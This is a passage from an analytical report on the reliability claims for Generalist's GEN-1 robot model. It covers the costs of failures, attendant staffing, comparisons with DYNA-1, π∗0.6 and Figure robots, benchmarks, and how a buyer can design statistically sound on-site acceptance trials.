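| The robot scratches a phone | $100 | 99.95% | $1 |
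| A whole line stops for two minutes | $167 | 99.97% | $1.67 |

At 99% reliability, failures cost the carton packer a cent or two for every 5 cents saved, while they would cost the phone packer a dollar.

That comparison assumes that every failed attempt scratches the phone, which is unlikely. The robot may miss the case, and then somebody puts the phone in by hand for about a dollar's worth of time. If one failure in 50 leaves a scratch, the average failure costs about $3 and the robot breaks even at a 98.3% success rate, which GEN-1 beats. If one in ten does, the average is nearly $11 and the robot needs more than 99.5%. A robot with a 99% success rate breaks even when about one failure in 25 leaves a scratch. Generalist doesn't break down GEN-1's failures by type, so a phone company can't tell from the 99% figure whether the robot would break even.

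Workers damage phones too, so only the robot's extra failures count against it. If workers already damage one phone in 1,000, a robot whose failures each cost $100 could damage 1.5 in 1,000 and still break even. A human error rate for the same job would be most useful here, but it has to come from the factory's own records, because it depends on the parts, the pace and how the factory defines an error.

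An inspection step can keep defects away from customers without improving the robot. If a camera catches 95% of bad boxes, only about one of GEN-1's 24 failures per shift gets through, and customers receive about 500 bad boxes per million instead of 10,000. But inspection costs money and rejects some good boxes. It also has to catch the most expensive faults. A flap that looks closed but springs open once the box is full costs far more than a visibly crumpled box, because by then someone has packed the goods and perhaps shipped them.

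### Several stations in a row

Many products pass through more than one workstation. If ten stations each succeed 99% of the time and any failure spoils the item, about 90% of items come through intact (0.99^10). For 99% to come through intact, each station needs a success rate of about 99.9%.

Stoppages add up even faster than spoiled items. Suppose the ten stations each take 12.1 seconds, nothing can wait between them, and any failure halts the whole line for two minutes while someone repairs the item. At 99% reliability per station, the line averages 0.1 failures per item, so it stops for 12 seconds for every 12.1 seconds of work, or about half the time. At 99.9% per station, it is stopped 9% of the time, the same as a single GEN-1 robot at 99%.

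Factories limit the disruption from a stoppage by keeping a small stock of part-finished items between stations, so that one station can stop while those on either side keep running. Ten boxes waiting after GEN-1 would cover a two-minute stoppage if the next station also took 12.1 seconds per box. The stock takes up floor space, and GEN-1 has to run slightly faster than the next station to rebuild it. This is one reason a first customer is likely to put a robot at a separate table rather than in the middle of an assembly line.

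### What the arm's 100,000 hours cover

The July press release from Elite Robots says that the arm's 100,000-hour mean time between failures "backed" GEN-1's runs of 1,800 blocks and 200 boxes. That figure, which equals more than 11 years of continuous work, applies to the arm, though a reader could take it to cover the whole system. At a 99% success rate, GEN-1 goes 20 minutes between failures, which is about 300,000 times shorter.

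The two figures measure different kinds of failure. One covers hardware failures, such as a seized joint or a dead motor, and the other covers task failures, such as a badly folded box, which can happen even when nothing is wrong with the arm.

A mean time between failures measures how often machines fail on average, usually in the middle of their working lives, rather than how long they last. Elite Robots' figure is 100,000 hours. If the failure rate is constant, an arm that works one shift a day, or about 2,000 hours a year, has a 2% chance of failing in any given year, and a two-armed robot has a 4% chance. Elite Robots doesn't say how it arrived at the figure, or whether it includes anything beyond the arm. GEN-1 also depends on grippers, cameras, cables and a computer, and gripper pads that touch cardboard thousands of times a day will probably wear out long before the joints do.

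The rates at which different faults stop a robot add up, so the most common fault dominates the total. GEN-1 would still stop about every 20 minutes if its arm lasted ten times as long, while halving its task failures would extend that to about 40 minutes. Weidman decides what engineers should work on using Pareto plots, which are bar charts that rank the causes of trouble by size. A Pareto plot for GEN-1 would show a tiny bar for arm failures compared with the one for task failures.

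Hardware reliability would matter more if the model improved. With a 99.99% success rate, a robot folding boxes in two shifts a day would fail at its task about once every two days. A worn gripper pad or a loose camera might then cause a noticeable share of the stoppages. Hardware faults also take longer to fix. An attendant can clear a crushed box in two minutes but may wait days for a new joint.

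### One attendant, many robots

A robot that needs help every 20 minutes is of little use if someone has to stand beside it all day. An attendant at $30 an hour costs $240 a shift, or about 11 cents for each of the 2,144 good boxes. If the attendant could fold as fast as GEN-1, the factory would do better to have the attendant fold the boxes without the robot.

The calculation changes when one person looks after several robots. Each robot needs attention about 9% of the time, so one attendant could manage 11 of them if no two ever stopped at once. But failures come at random, and when two robots stop together, one has to wait. The results below come from the standard queueing model for this situation, which assumes that failures are independent and that repair times vary randomly around the two-minute average.

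| Success rate | Robots per attendant | Time the attendant is busy | Time each robot loses | Attendant's cost per good box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 9% | 9% | 11 cents |
| 99% | 5 | 43% | 13% | 2.3 cents |
| 99% | 10 | 78% | 21% | 1.3 cents |
| 99.9% | 50 | 49% | 1.8% | 0.2 cents |

With five robots at 99%, the arrangement looks reasonable, and the attendant has more than half the shift free to bring card and take away finished boxes. With ten, each robot spends a fifth of its time waiting or under repair. At 99.9%, one person can look after 50 robots, and each loses less than 2% of its time. Going from 99% to 99.9% added only 10% to one robot's output, but it cuts the cost of supervision per robot to about a tenth of what it was with five robots.

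A remote supervisor doesn't have to walk across the factory floor to help a robot. They can work from another city and switch between sites when one is quiet. Ultra's 96.4% may be a share of working time, as another Physical Intelligence partner's autonomy figures are. If so, its staff controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra also uses the interventions as training data for its next model. However, a remote operator can only do what the robot's own arms can do, so somebody on site still has to deal with problems such as a torn carton wedged under the table.

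The queueing model is optimistic because robots in the same building often fold card from the same delivery, so a stiff batch affects all of them at once. If the failure rate of ten robots rose from 1% to 4% for an afternoon, they would need help faster than one attendant could respond, and on average only two or three of them would be folding at any moment. A factory has to staff for afternoons like that or accept the lost output.

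### Whether 99% is enough

A 99% success rate is easiest to justify where failures cost little and the work changes too often to warrant a specialized machine. Suppose a conventional carton folder fails once in 10,000 boxes but needs $20,000 of new tooling for each box design. At $1.50 per failure, GEN-1's extra failures cost about 1.5 cents a box, so the savings from fewer failures would cover the tooling only after about 1.3 million boxes of the same design. One GEN-1 robot would need more than 600 shifts to fold that many. A business that changes its packaging every season would never recover the tooling cost this way.

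This leaves out the conventional machine's speed, which could pay for the tooling much sooner. It also assumes that GEN-1 costs little to set up for a new box. Generalist's figure of one hour of robot data per task suggests this, but the company hasn't published what a customer pays for that hour, for the training that follows, or for the trials needed to show that the robot has reached 99% again.

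A customer's failure rate can also fall after the first day. Weave, which runs laundry-folding robots on Physical Intelligence's models, reported that adding its own data to the pretraining halved interventions per load. If data from a customer's boxes helped GEN-1 as much, it would fail 12 times a shift instead of 24.

However, a 99% success rate is well short of what is needed when each item is valuable, the stations depend on one another or nobody is nearby. Work on phones can meet all three conditions. On an electronics line with no stock between stations, a robot that fails once in every 100 attempts could stop the line several times an hour, and an occasional scratched screen could cancel out the robot's savings. At 15.5 seconds a phone and a 99% success rate, GEN-1 would fail about once every 26 minutes.

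The argument that failures are easy to recover from also depends on someone noticing them. A robot that stops and asks for help loses two minutes, but if it carries on without detecting the failure, the bad box may cost a great deal once it reaches a packing machine or a customer. Generalist reports how often GEN-1 succeeds but not how often it detects its own failures. For a factory that wants one attendant to look after ten robots, that detection rate may matter more than whether the success rate is 99% or 99.5%.

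## Comparing GEN-1 with other robots' long runs and workplace records

Other robot models worked for hours without help before GEN-1. Dyna Robotics, a California start-up, reported a 24-hour run in April 2025, and Physical Intelligence showed robots making coffee, folding laundry and building boxes for hours in November 2025. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, has since published much longer records.

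No fair comparison of GEN-1 with these robots is available. It would need the same task, definition of success and working conditions for every robot, and someone other than the sellers to do the counting. Each company chose its own task and rules, and supplied the counts given below.

| Robot or model | Task | Longest run or record | Success rate | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-1 | Folding napkins | 24 hours, at least 700 napkins | 99.4% | Company test |
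| π∗0.6 | Making espresso drinks | 13 hours | Over 90% | Office |
| π∗0.6 | Folding varied laundry | Over 2 hours, 50 items | Below 90% on the hardest item | Unfamiliar home |
| π∗0.6 | Building and labelling boxes | 59 boxes | About 90% | Factory |
| GEN-1 | Folding boxes | 200 boxes | 99% | Company test |
| GEN-1 | Packing blocks | 1,800 blocks | Not published | Company test |
| Figure 03 | Sorting packages | Over 200 hours, about 249,560 packages | Not published | Company headquarters |
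| Figure 02 | Loading parts | 11 months, over 90,000 parts | Not published | BMW car factory |

The success rates for π∗0.6 come from separate timed tests, not from the long runs beside them.

### Dyna's napkins, a year before GEN-1

In Dyna's test, two robot arms took a cloth napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin. Pierce (2025) reports in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* that the arms folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, at 60% of human speed and with a 99.4% success rate. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports more than 700 napkins and describes the run as an internal test.

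Either count is stronger evidence than GEN-1's 200 boxes that a robot can keep working by itself. With no interventions, the 95% lower bound on the share of napkins that needed no help is 99.6% for either 700 or 850 napkins, compared with 98.5% for GEN-1's boxes. Dyna's run has the same weakness as Generalist's, though, because nobody outside the company knows how many attempts came before it. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that the robot first needed frequent help, then managed 8 hours alone, then 24 hours at limited output, and finally more than 24 hours at high output.

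A run "without intervention" can still include failures. A 99.4% success rate over 850 napkins means about five bad ones, yet Dyna Robotics (2025) reported no human intervention during the run. If both figures describe the same 24 hours, the robot must have left some bad napkins in the bin and carried on. GEN-1's box run could also include failures that no one corrected.

Dyna's robot was slow, folding 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 102 seconds. That time includes lifting a single napkin off the stack, which is tricky. If this was 60% of human speed, a person would need about a minute per napkin, which seems long for four folds. The 60% figure may describe the robot's faster stretches.

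Dyna called DYNA-1 the first "commercial-ready" robot foundation model. A year later, Generalist wrote in *GEN-1* that it believed its model was the first general-purpose one to master simple physical tasks. If mastery means a success rate of about 99% on one delicate task over a long run, Dyna has the earlier claim. Generalist has the stronger claim if mastery must cover several different tasks, since it published 99% for vacuums, boxes and phones. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* says that no other model known to its writer had shown such a range of control on simple, dexterous tasks.

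### Longer jobs at lower success rates

π∗0.6 did harder jobs than DYNA-1 and failed more often. To make a double espresso, the robot fills a portafilter (the handled metal basket that holds the coffee) at the grinder, presses the grounds down, locks the portafilter into the machine, fetches a cup, runs the shot and serves it. Amin and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the robot finished within 200 seconds and made no critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee. It succeeded more than 90% of the time.

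That could mean nearly ten times as many failures per attempt as GEN-1's 99% success rate, but the robot has many more chances to fail in each attempt. If the job had seven steps and the robot had to get every one right, a 90% success rate would correspond to about 98.5% per step. Folding a box also takes several steps, so this explains only some of the difference.

The factory boxes are closer to GEN-1's task. In timed tests, π∗0.6 succeeded about 90% of the time at both folding the box and labelling it. A robot with a 90% success rate would complete 59 boxes in a row only about once in 500 tries, yet Physical Intelligence showed a run of 59 "without interruption". The most likely explanation is the time limit. Most failures in the timed tests came from running out of time, which would not interrupt a continuous run. The 59-box run is therefore good evidence that the robot could keep working,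 but weak evidence about its success rate.

Even the length of a run can be uncertain. Amin and colleagues write in their paper that the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, but in their post introducing the model, they write that it made drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which is 18 hours. The longer figure may include breaks.

Physical Intelligence's best published success rate comes from a much narrower test. The robot had to fold one orange T-shirt, which always started flat on the table, so that the collar ended up centered and facing up. Amin and colleagues chose a starting position from which the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 practice attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

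Generalist's T-shirt evidence doesn't clearly beat that. The company has published no success rate for shirts, only the run of 86, and a robot that succeeded 97% of the time would fold 86 in a row about 7% of the time. Generalist may also have counted a shirt whose collar faced down. GEN-1 could still be well ahead on shirts, but the company would have to publish a success rate and a scoring rule to show it.

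### Generalist's answer to the earlier results

Generalist anticipated this comparison in its announcement, arguing that earlier general models with success rates above 90% depended on "enormous teleoperation datasets", which are expensive and hard to enlarge. It adds that high performance has usually come from using data collected on one particular system, a narrow set of tasks, or simple tasks.

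Physical Intelligence relied on robot demonstrations in pretraining, so the point about teleoperation is fair. If GEN-1's figures are right, they show that a model can reach 99% reliability on some tasks without any robot data in its pretraining, which no result from DYNA-1 or π∗0.6 had shown.

This matters more to Generalist and its investors than to a factory. A manufacturer spends money or time on the data and practice its own task needs, but it doesn't pay directly for recordings that a supplier made years ago. Generalist's one hour per task looks small by that measure, provided it includes the robot's practice.

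The complaint about narrow tasks applies more to DYNA-1's napkin task than to π∗0.6's work. Physical Intelligence trained π∗0.6 on many kinds of robot and then adapted it to three quite different jobs, at least two of them more complex than anything Generalist published for GEN-1. Generalist also adapted GEN-1 to each task separately, so both companies make specialized versions of a general model. GEN-1's versions have higher published success rates, while π∗0.6's do longer jobs.

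Earlier results also come from academic groups, which have used reinforcement learning to train robots through practice for many years. Amin and colleagues cite many such projects, including RL-100, which appeared in October 2025. They say earlier attempts to train large robot models this way covered tasks like moving a bowl, unfolding a mat and pushing objects around a table. Generalist's claim is about general-purpose models, so a small model that never failed at one of these tasks would not refute it, though it would undermine any broader claim that GEN-1 was the first robot to be so reliable.

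Generalist can claim a narrower first than the headline suggests. Before April 2026, Dyna had reported similar reliability, and Physical Intelligence had reported long runs on harder work. Generalist's new contribution was to report 99% on three tasks, at higher speed and with about an hour of robot data for each.

### What workplace records add

A workplace record is more relevant to a buyer than a company's own demonstration, even if the workplace numbers look worse. In a customer's building, the robot has to deal with whatever arrives for the whole shift, while a company can set up its own test with tidy stacks of card and good lighting.

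Figure's work for BMW is the longest record here. According to Sacra's *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel*, a research note for investors, the Figure 02 robot worked 10-hour shifts for 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts. If it worked five days a week, it loaded a part about every 95 seconds. The total counts only finished work, so we can't tell from it how many parts the robot dropped or how often someone had to help.

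The BMW record shows a kind of problem that a run of a few hours is likely to miss. Figure used what it learned there about the electronics in the robot's forearms and wrists in designing its next model, Figure 03. A factory that plans to keep a robot for years needs to know which parts break after six months, and Generalist's published runs are far too short to show that.

Heise reports that Dyna's robots also work for customers, up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other service businesses. Heise gives a success rate of over 99%, but that figure comes from Dyna's internal tests and may not hold in a busy laundry.

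The most informative workplace accounts come from Ultra and Weave, the order-packing and laundry companies that use Physical Intelligence's models. Ultra's account, published by Physical Intelligence, gives its robots' success rate and hourly output with 95% confidence intervals. Neither Dyna nor Generalist gave such intervals with its headline results. Ultra's output chart covers 125 to 175 items an hour, or one every 21 to 29 seconds. Ultra's remote staff correct the robot's mistakes, so the share of shipped orders that are correct is a poor measure of how well the model works alone.

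Weave's laundry robots show how much it matters what counts as an intervention. Weave's remote specialists step in until the fold is presentable, so correcting a bad fold counts as an intervention even if the robot would have carried on. This is close to the strict definition under which GEN-1's box run would mean 200 good boxes. Weave plots its interventions per full load on a scale that goes up to 20, so the robots probably still needed help several times in each load. That looks far worse than 86 T-shirts in a row, but Weave's robots were folding customers' clothes of all shapes and fabrics, and its count included bad folds.

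These accounts come from Ultra and Weave, which have an interest in making their robots look good, and not from the warehouse or laundromat that pays for the work. But they report problems that a promotional video would leave out. GEN-1 has no comparable public account, although Generalist gave the model to early-access partners on the day of the announcement.

### Two hundred hours on a livestream

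In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its newer humanoid robots picking up boxes and shipping bags, turning each one barcode down, and placing it on a conveyor belt. Figure had planned to stream for eight hours but kept going because so many people watched. When Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) was published, the company had counted roughly 249,560 packages, or about one every 2.9 seconds. The robots took turns during the run, so no single robot worked for the full 200 hours.

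A livestream is harder to cherry-pick than an edited video, because viewers see the failures as they happen and the company can't quietly start again after a bad first hour. The company can still choose when to begin and stop. Notebookcheck reports that Figure streamed from its own headquarters in San José, so no customer's packages or deadlines were involved.

On the second day, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said the robots had sorted more than 30,000 packages with "zero failures". Taken literally, that would support a success rate of at least 99.99%. However, an outside expert quoted in Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* had seen barcodes facing the wrong way and a package knocked off. Adcock presumably meant the robots had never stopped working, but a warehouse would count a package with a hidden barcode as a failure, because the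 scanner further down the line couldn't read it.

This is the same ambiguity as in GEN-1's box run, except that here the public could watch the mistakes at normal speed. Generalist could remove much of the doubt about its own runs by releasing the full recordings at a speed that lets viewers inspect each box.

Noqta also reports a ten-hour contest in which a human sorter narrowly beat the robots. This result is more useful than the total number of packages because it shows how fast a person does the same job.

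People may also read too much into the stream because the robots look human. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, explains that a dancing robot arm may just seem cool, while a humanoid doing the same move can lead people to more misleading assumptions. A humanoid that can sort packages may be able to do nothing else, even though a person who can sort packages could also unload a van. In that respect, the humanoid is no different from GEN-1's two arms at a desk.

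### Success in unfamiliar homes

So far the robots had mostly worked in places their developers knew. In September 2026, Figure tested a robot running a model called Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that the robot had never entered. Its tasks were to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Helix 2.5 completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour.

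Figure published its counts, which the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) as 237 successes in 420 trials, with blind evaluation. If the trials were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. But there were about 14 trials per home, and an awkward bedroom would affect several of them, so the real margin is probably wider. Figure's result is still much easier to judge than Generalist's 99%, for which the number of trials is unknown.

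Figure's scoring rules were strict, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. A towel had to be fully folded and in the basket. Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if a person stepped in even once for safety. For each task, the company used the same version of the model in every home and checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in that task's training data.

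Figure calls this "zero-shot" performance. The homes and objects were new, but Figure had already trained the model on data from the same three chores in other places.

The 43-percentage-point gap between Helix 2.5's 56% and GEN-1's 99% doesn't show how much a change of place lowers the success rate, because the two tests differ in too many other ways. Helix 2.5 has to put away 14 toys in a row, and a robot that succeeded with each toy 96% of the time would clear the whole room only 56% of the time. Helix 2.5 also has to walk, keep its balance and look for things, while GEN-1's work is brought to it.

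Figure's older model, Helix 02, needed training data from the place where it would work. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate at a single site while working in 30 unfamiliar homes and using half as much adaptation data. So Helix 02 also succeeded only about 56% of the time, even at a site it had trained on. The success rate was low because the chores were difficult, not just because the homes were unfamiliar.

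The same tests give outside support to Generalist's claim that pretraining helps. Figure compared two models with the same design, training settings and task data, but different pretraining on human behaviour. The pretraining raised success by 47 percentage points. When Generalist compared GEN-0 with a version trained from scratch, pretraining raised the average by 45 points. The two figures are close by coincidence, since the tasks have little in common, but Figure's result is also consistent with the gains that Zheng and colleagues found from human video.

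Generalist has not published a test like Figure's for GEN-1. Physical Intelligence's closest equivalent is the run in which π∗0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home. According to the TWIRL newsletter, that ability to handle novelty is more impressive than GEN-1's 86 T-shirts. Repeatability matters more for a factory that makes one product at one bench, but a company that wants to move a robot between sites or change its packaging every month needs evidence of both.

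### What independent benchmarks measure

PhAIL, the test of moving objects between bins, is the benchmark that comes closest to measuring what matters in a factory. Positronic Robotics, which runs it, has no model of its own in the test. A computer randomly picks which model runs next, and the operator doesn't know which it picked.

Arkhangelskiy's main score combines speed with reliability. He measures how long a model takes per item, up to a limit of 240 seconds, and counts a permanently lost item as the full 240. A robot that took 12 seconds per item and lost one in 100 would average 14.3 seconds. The score is the average time of a person steering the same arm divided by the model's average. Speed and reliability therefore come from the same attempts, which isn't certain for GEN-1's box figures.

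These are the results from May 2026.

| Model | Developer | Speed score, with a person at 100% | Episodes with a safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | 13.8% | 7 of 165 |
| GR00T N1.6 | Nvidia | 13.3% | 7 of 165 |
| ACT | Academic researchers | 10.5% | 3 of 151 |
| SmolVLA | Hugging Face | 6.4% | 22 of 118 |

The top two are too close to separate. All four look poor beside GEN-1's 1,800 blocks, especially since Arkhangelskiy trained each on about 13 hours of demonstrations and GEN-1 had one hour. But he used each developer's standard training recipe without tuning it, while Generalist spent months refining GEN-1. His objects were also more varied than blocks. GEN-1 is probably better at this kind of work than the four public models, but the two sets of figures can't show by how much.

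One of Arkhangelskiy's checks shows why figures from different laboratories are hard to compare. GR00T's completion rate changed by 22 percentage points when the camera and one of the bins were on opposite sides instead of the same side. That is more than the 18-point gap between GEN-1 (99%) and GEN-0 (81%) on boxes. Generalist presumably kept its set-up fixed when it compared those two models, but no part of the set-up was held constant between its tests and Dyna's.

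In RoboArena, evaluators at several sites run two models on the same task and record which did better. The results are used to calculate Elo scores, as in chess. In the usual Elo formula, a model 200 points ahead should win about 76% of its comparisons. The score is relative, so a factory can't learn from it whether the better model works 99% of the time or 30%. Arkhangelskiy also points out that RoboArena's rankings come without confidence intervals.

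Absolute scores on general benchmarks can be very low. NVIDIA runs a simulated benchmark called RoboLab, whose rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's Elo scores. In one group of RoboLab trials, π0 succeeded 27 times in 420, or 6.4%, and GR00T N1.6 succeeded 42 times. π0 also folded the box in Generalist's speed comparison, after training on that task. A robot model's success rate varies by task and depends heavily on how much its developers prepared it for that task.

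PhAIL's published results don't include a Generalist model. Positronic accepts submissions, but an outside laboratory can't download and test GEN-1 as it can π0.5, because Generalist offers GEN-1 to partners on request. Cost is another obstacle. The newsletter post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that benchmarks are expensive to run and that few of the many in existence keep adding new results. It argues that robotics still has no equivalent of the public arena where people compare chatbots.

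### Evidence on GEN-1 from outside the company

Outside coverage of GEN-1 mostly repeats Generalist's numbers. The Robot Report, SiliconANGLE and Ars Technica covered the launch without testing the robot. The TWIRL newsletter offers an informed opinion, but its writer worked from the announcement and the videos.

Elite Robots helped Generalist with "algorithm validation", but its press release doesn't independently confirm the April figures, because it only repeats them and gives no trial counts or results of its own.

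None of these sources includes measurements of GEN-1 by a customer or an independent laboratory. Partners have had access since April and may well have measured it privately. A failure rate from one of them, with the number of attempts and the definition of a failure, would be better evidence than any further run that Generalist films itself, even if the rate were 3% rather than 1%.

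## Testing the claim at one's own site

A manufacturer with access to GEN-1 can run the robot on its own product and measure most of what Generalist has left out. Buyer and seller should agree on the rules before the trial starts, in this order: what counts as a success and what counts as an intervention, which parts and conditions the trial covers, how many attempts it includes, and when it stops.

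### Definitions, parts and conditions

With a good definition of success, two people who judge the same box independently will reach the same verdict. For a carton, the definition might require that every flap is tucked in, no tear is longer than 5 millimetres, the box stays shut when lifted, and the robot finishes within 40 seconds. The robot may retry after a mistake within that time. The attempt begins when the robot first reaches for the card, so an abandoned attempt counts as a failure.

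Refolding a box, freeing a jammed card, restarting the software and steering the arm remotely should all count as interventions. The two sides can list refilling the card stack once an hour as an exception, because it is ordinary work. They should also list the events that void an attempt, such as a power cut or a forklift hitting the table, and calculate the success rate with and without the voided attempts.

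The buyer should draw the trial cartons at random from its own warehouse, because a seller's engineer will tend to pick the tidy ones on top of the pallet. If one carton in ten normally arrives with a soft corner, the same should be true in the trial. The trial should use different cartons from those the seller used to collect its hour of robot data. Once the seller has finished tuning the robot, both sides should record the software version, and nobody should change it until the trial ends.

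### How many attempts

The target should be the lowest success rate the buyer can accept, which depends on how serious a failure would be. Showing a rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence takes 299 attempts with no failures, by the same formula that gave the bound for Generalist's 200 boxes. A longer trial can allow a failure or two and still show the same rate.

| Attempts | Failures allowed | Folding time at 12.1 s | Chance that a 99.5% robot passes | Chance that a 99.9% robot passes |
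|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 1 h | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 1 h 35 min | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 2 h 7 min | 39% | 97% |

A robot with a true success rate of exactly 99% passes any of these trials only 5% of the time, so a seller who promises 99% needs a robot that is clearly better than that to have a good chance of passing. The longer trials give a good robot a better chance, because one failed box doesn't end them, without making it easier for a bad robot to pass.

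Showing a 99.9% success rate takes 2,995 attempts without a failure, or about ten hours of folding. Even a robot with a true success rate of 99.99% would fail that trial about a quarter of the time.

The buyer has to choose one row of the table in advance. If it plans 299 attempts but extends the trial to 473 after one failure and to 628 after a second, a robot with a success rate of exactly 99% would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. A buyer that wants all three chances can allow a third of the 5% risk for each, which raises the first stage from 299 attempts without a failure to 408. Stopping early to reject a robot does not increase the risk of wrongly passing one. In the 628-attempt trial, the buyer can stop at the third failure, which a robot with a 97% success rate would reach after about 100 boxes on average.

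### Why an hour of folding should take a week

At 12.1 seconds each, 299 folds take about an hour, or 1 hour 50 minutes if fetching and placing add 10 seconds per box. But if the trial is run in a single session, the card might all come from one pallet, so the attempts wouldn't be independent. The trial would also miss things that happen once a day, such as the cold start in the morning, low sun through a window, or a cleaner nudging a camera.

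A better plan is to score 45 boxes in each of 14 shifts, two a day for seven days. The total of 630 boxes is enough for the trial that allows two failures. The robot works throughout each shift, and the buyer picks the start time of each scored block of 45 at random, without telling the seller, so that some blocks come early and others after the motors have been warm for hours.

Spreading the trial across conditions doesn't make it conclusive about each one. If a tenth of the 630 cartons are worn and the robot folds all 63 of them, the lower bound on its success rate for worn cartons is only 95.4%.

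### Keeping the log and scoring the boxes

The log should have a line for every attempt, including voided ones. Each line should record the time, the batch of card, the software version, the gripper's age, how long the box took, the result, the step where any failure began, and how long a person spent fixing it. The success rate, the cycle time and the time people spend fixing failures can then all be calculated from the same attempts.

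Someone who doesn't work for the seller should score the boxes, preferably without having watched the robot fold them. The buyer can mix in some boxes that its own workers folded. If the scorer doesn't know which are which, the trial also produces a human error rate for the same job.

Scoring mistakes matter a great deal when the trial allows only two failures. TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, had separate staff recheck about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-robot trials. The second reviewers disagreed about success in 2.31% of cases. At that rate, reviewers would disagree about 14 or 15 of 628 boxes. Boxes may be easier to judge than the team's kitchen tasks, but the buyer should still have two people score every box independently and a third score any they disagree about.

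### What to vary

A robot that works well in familiar conditions can fail often after a small change. In one test in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, a two-armed robot cleaned up a spill in 80% of attempts when the towel was white and the mug was short and blue, but in 28% when the towel was checkered and the mug was taller and cyan. That robot had learned from 150 demonstrations without GEN-1's pretraining, so GEN-1 may well cope better, and the buyer can test this in an afternoon.

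The robot passes or fails on the trial with the ordinary mix of cartons. The buyer should also run separate blocks of trials, changing one condition at a time, to learn what makes the robot fail.

| Change | Likely pattern in the log |
|---|---|
| New batch of card | Failures start with the first box of the batch and stop when it runs out |
| Worn or damp cartons | Failures follow particular cartons, with slipped grips and flaps that spring open |
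| Different lighting | Missed grasps return at the same hour each day, whatever the carton |
| Jostled parts | Success may hold up while folding times lengthen, because the robot recovers from more slips |
| Replaced gripper | Failures at one step jump right after the change, and don't fade |

These patterns are only expectations, and two causes can produce similar results. If a new batch arrives on the day someone changes the gripper, the log can't show which change affected the results, so the buyer should schedule the changes on different days and repeat each one. A few combinations are also worth testing, such as worn cartons in dim light, because a robot may cope with either but not both.

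Thirty boxes per change are enough to find a serious weakness. If the robot fails on 10% of worn cartons, a test of 30 has a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. If it fails on 3%, the chance is only 60%.

### Comparing two models fairly

A buyer may also want to compare GEN-1 with a rival, or a new version with the old one. The Toyota Research Institute (TRI) study that Rivière and Denain cite is a good template. The TRI team ran 50 blind trials on real robots for each combination of model, task and condition. The person running the robot never knew which model was in control. The team grouped the trials into bundles, and within each bundle the robot tried the same starting arrangement of objects once under every model, in random order. To reset the scene, staff overlaid the desired arrangement on the live camera picture and moved the objects until the two matched.

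Alternating the models matters because conditions change during a test. If one model runs in the morning and the other in the afternoon, the second gets a more worn gripper and a more tired operator. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) also alternates models, so that changes in lighting, wear and attention affect each one about equally. If loading a model takes several minutes, a factory could instead give each model blocks of 20 boxes and run the blocks in random order.

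Blinding is harder with GEN-1, because anyone can tell a 12-second fold from a 34-second one. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) describes a protocol that helps with this. A computer hides the models' names and shuffles the queue, the operator only runs the robot and records the attempt, and scoring happens separately. Operators take breaks between groups of models to limit fatigue. Generalist AI used blind comparisons for GEN-0, so a request for one shouldn't surprise the company.

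A company can also run pairwise comparisons across many different scenes, as in *RoboArena* (2025), instead of matching starting positions. This would suit a company choosing one robot for a dozen plants better than a company with one packing table.

The number of trials needed depends on how far apart the models' success rates are. TRI deliberately made its tasks hard enough to bring success rates near 50%, where differences between models are easiest to see. A factory comparing two good models can't choose its task this way. For an 80% chance of telling a 97% success rate from a 99% one, it would need about 770 boxes from each model. Telling 99% from 99.5% would take about 4,700 from each.

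### Stopping a comparison early

Sequential tests save trials when one model is obviously better. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running measure of the evidence, X, that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply it:

X_new = X_old × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ is the new model's result and r₀ the old model's, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets using only the earlier pairs. With ξ at 0.5, X grows by half when only the new model succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and stays the same when both succeed or both fail. Once X reaches 20, which would take eight wins for the new model if it had no losses, the evaluator stops and concludes that the new model is better.

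If the new model is actually no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore check X after every pair and still have at most a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the new model is better.

Snyder and colleagues reanalysed five of TRI's real-robot comparisons, for which a fixed plan would use 500 trials. The best sequential test that scored only success or failure needed 376 trials. Their own method, which gave partial credit for each completed step, needed 286. Partial credit is useful for choosing between versions, but the acceptance trial should count only full successes, because an unfinished box can't be shipped.

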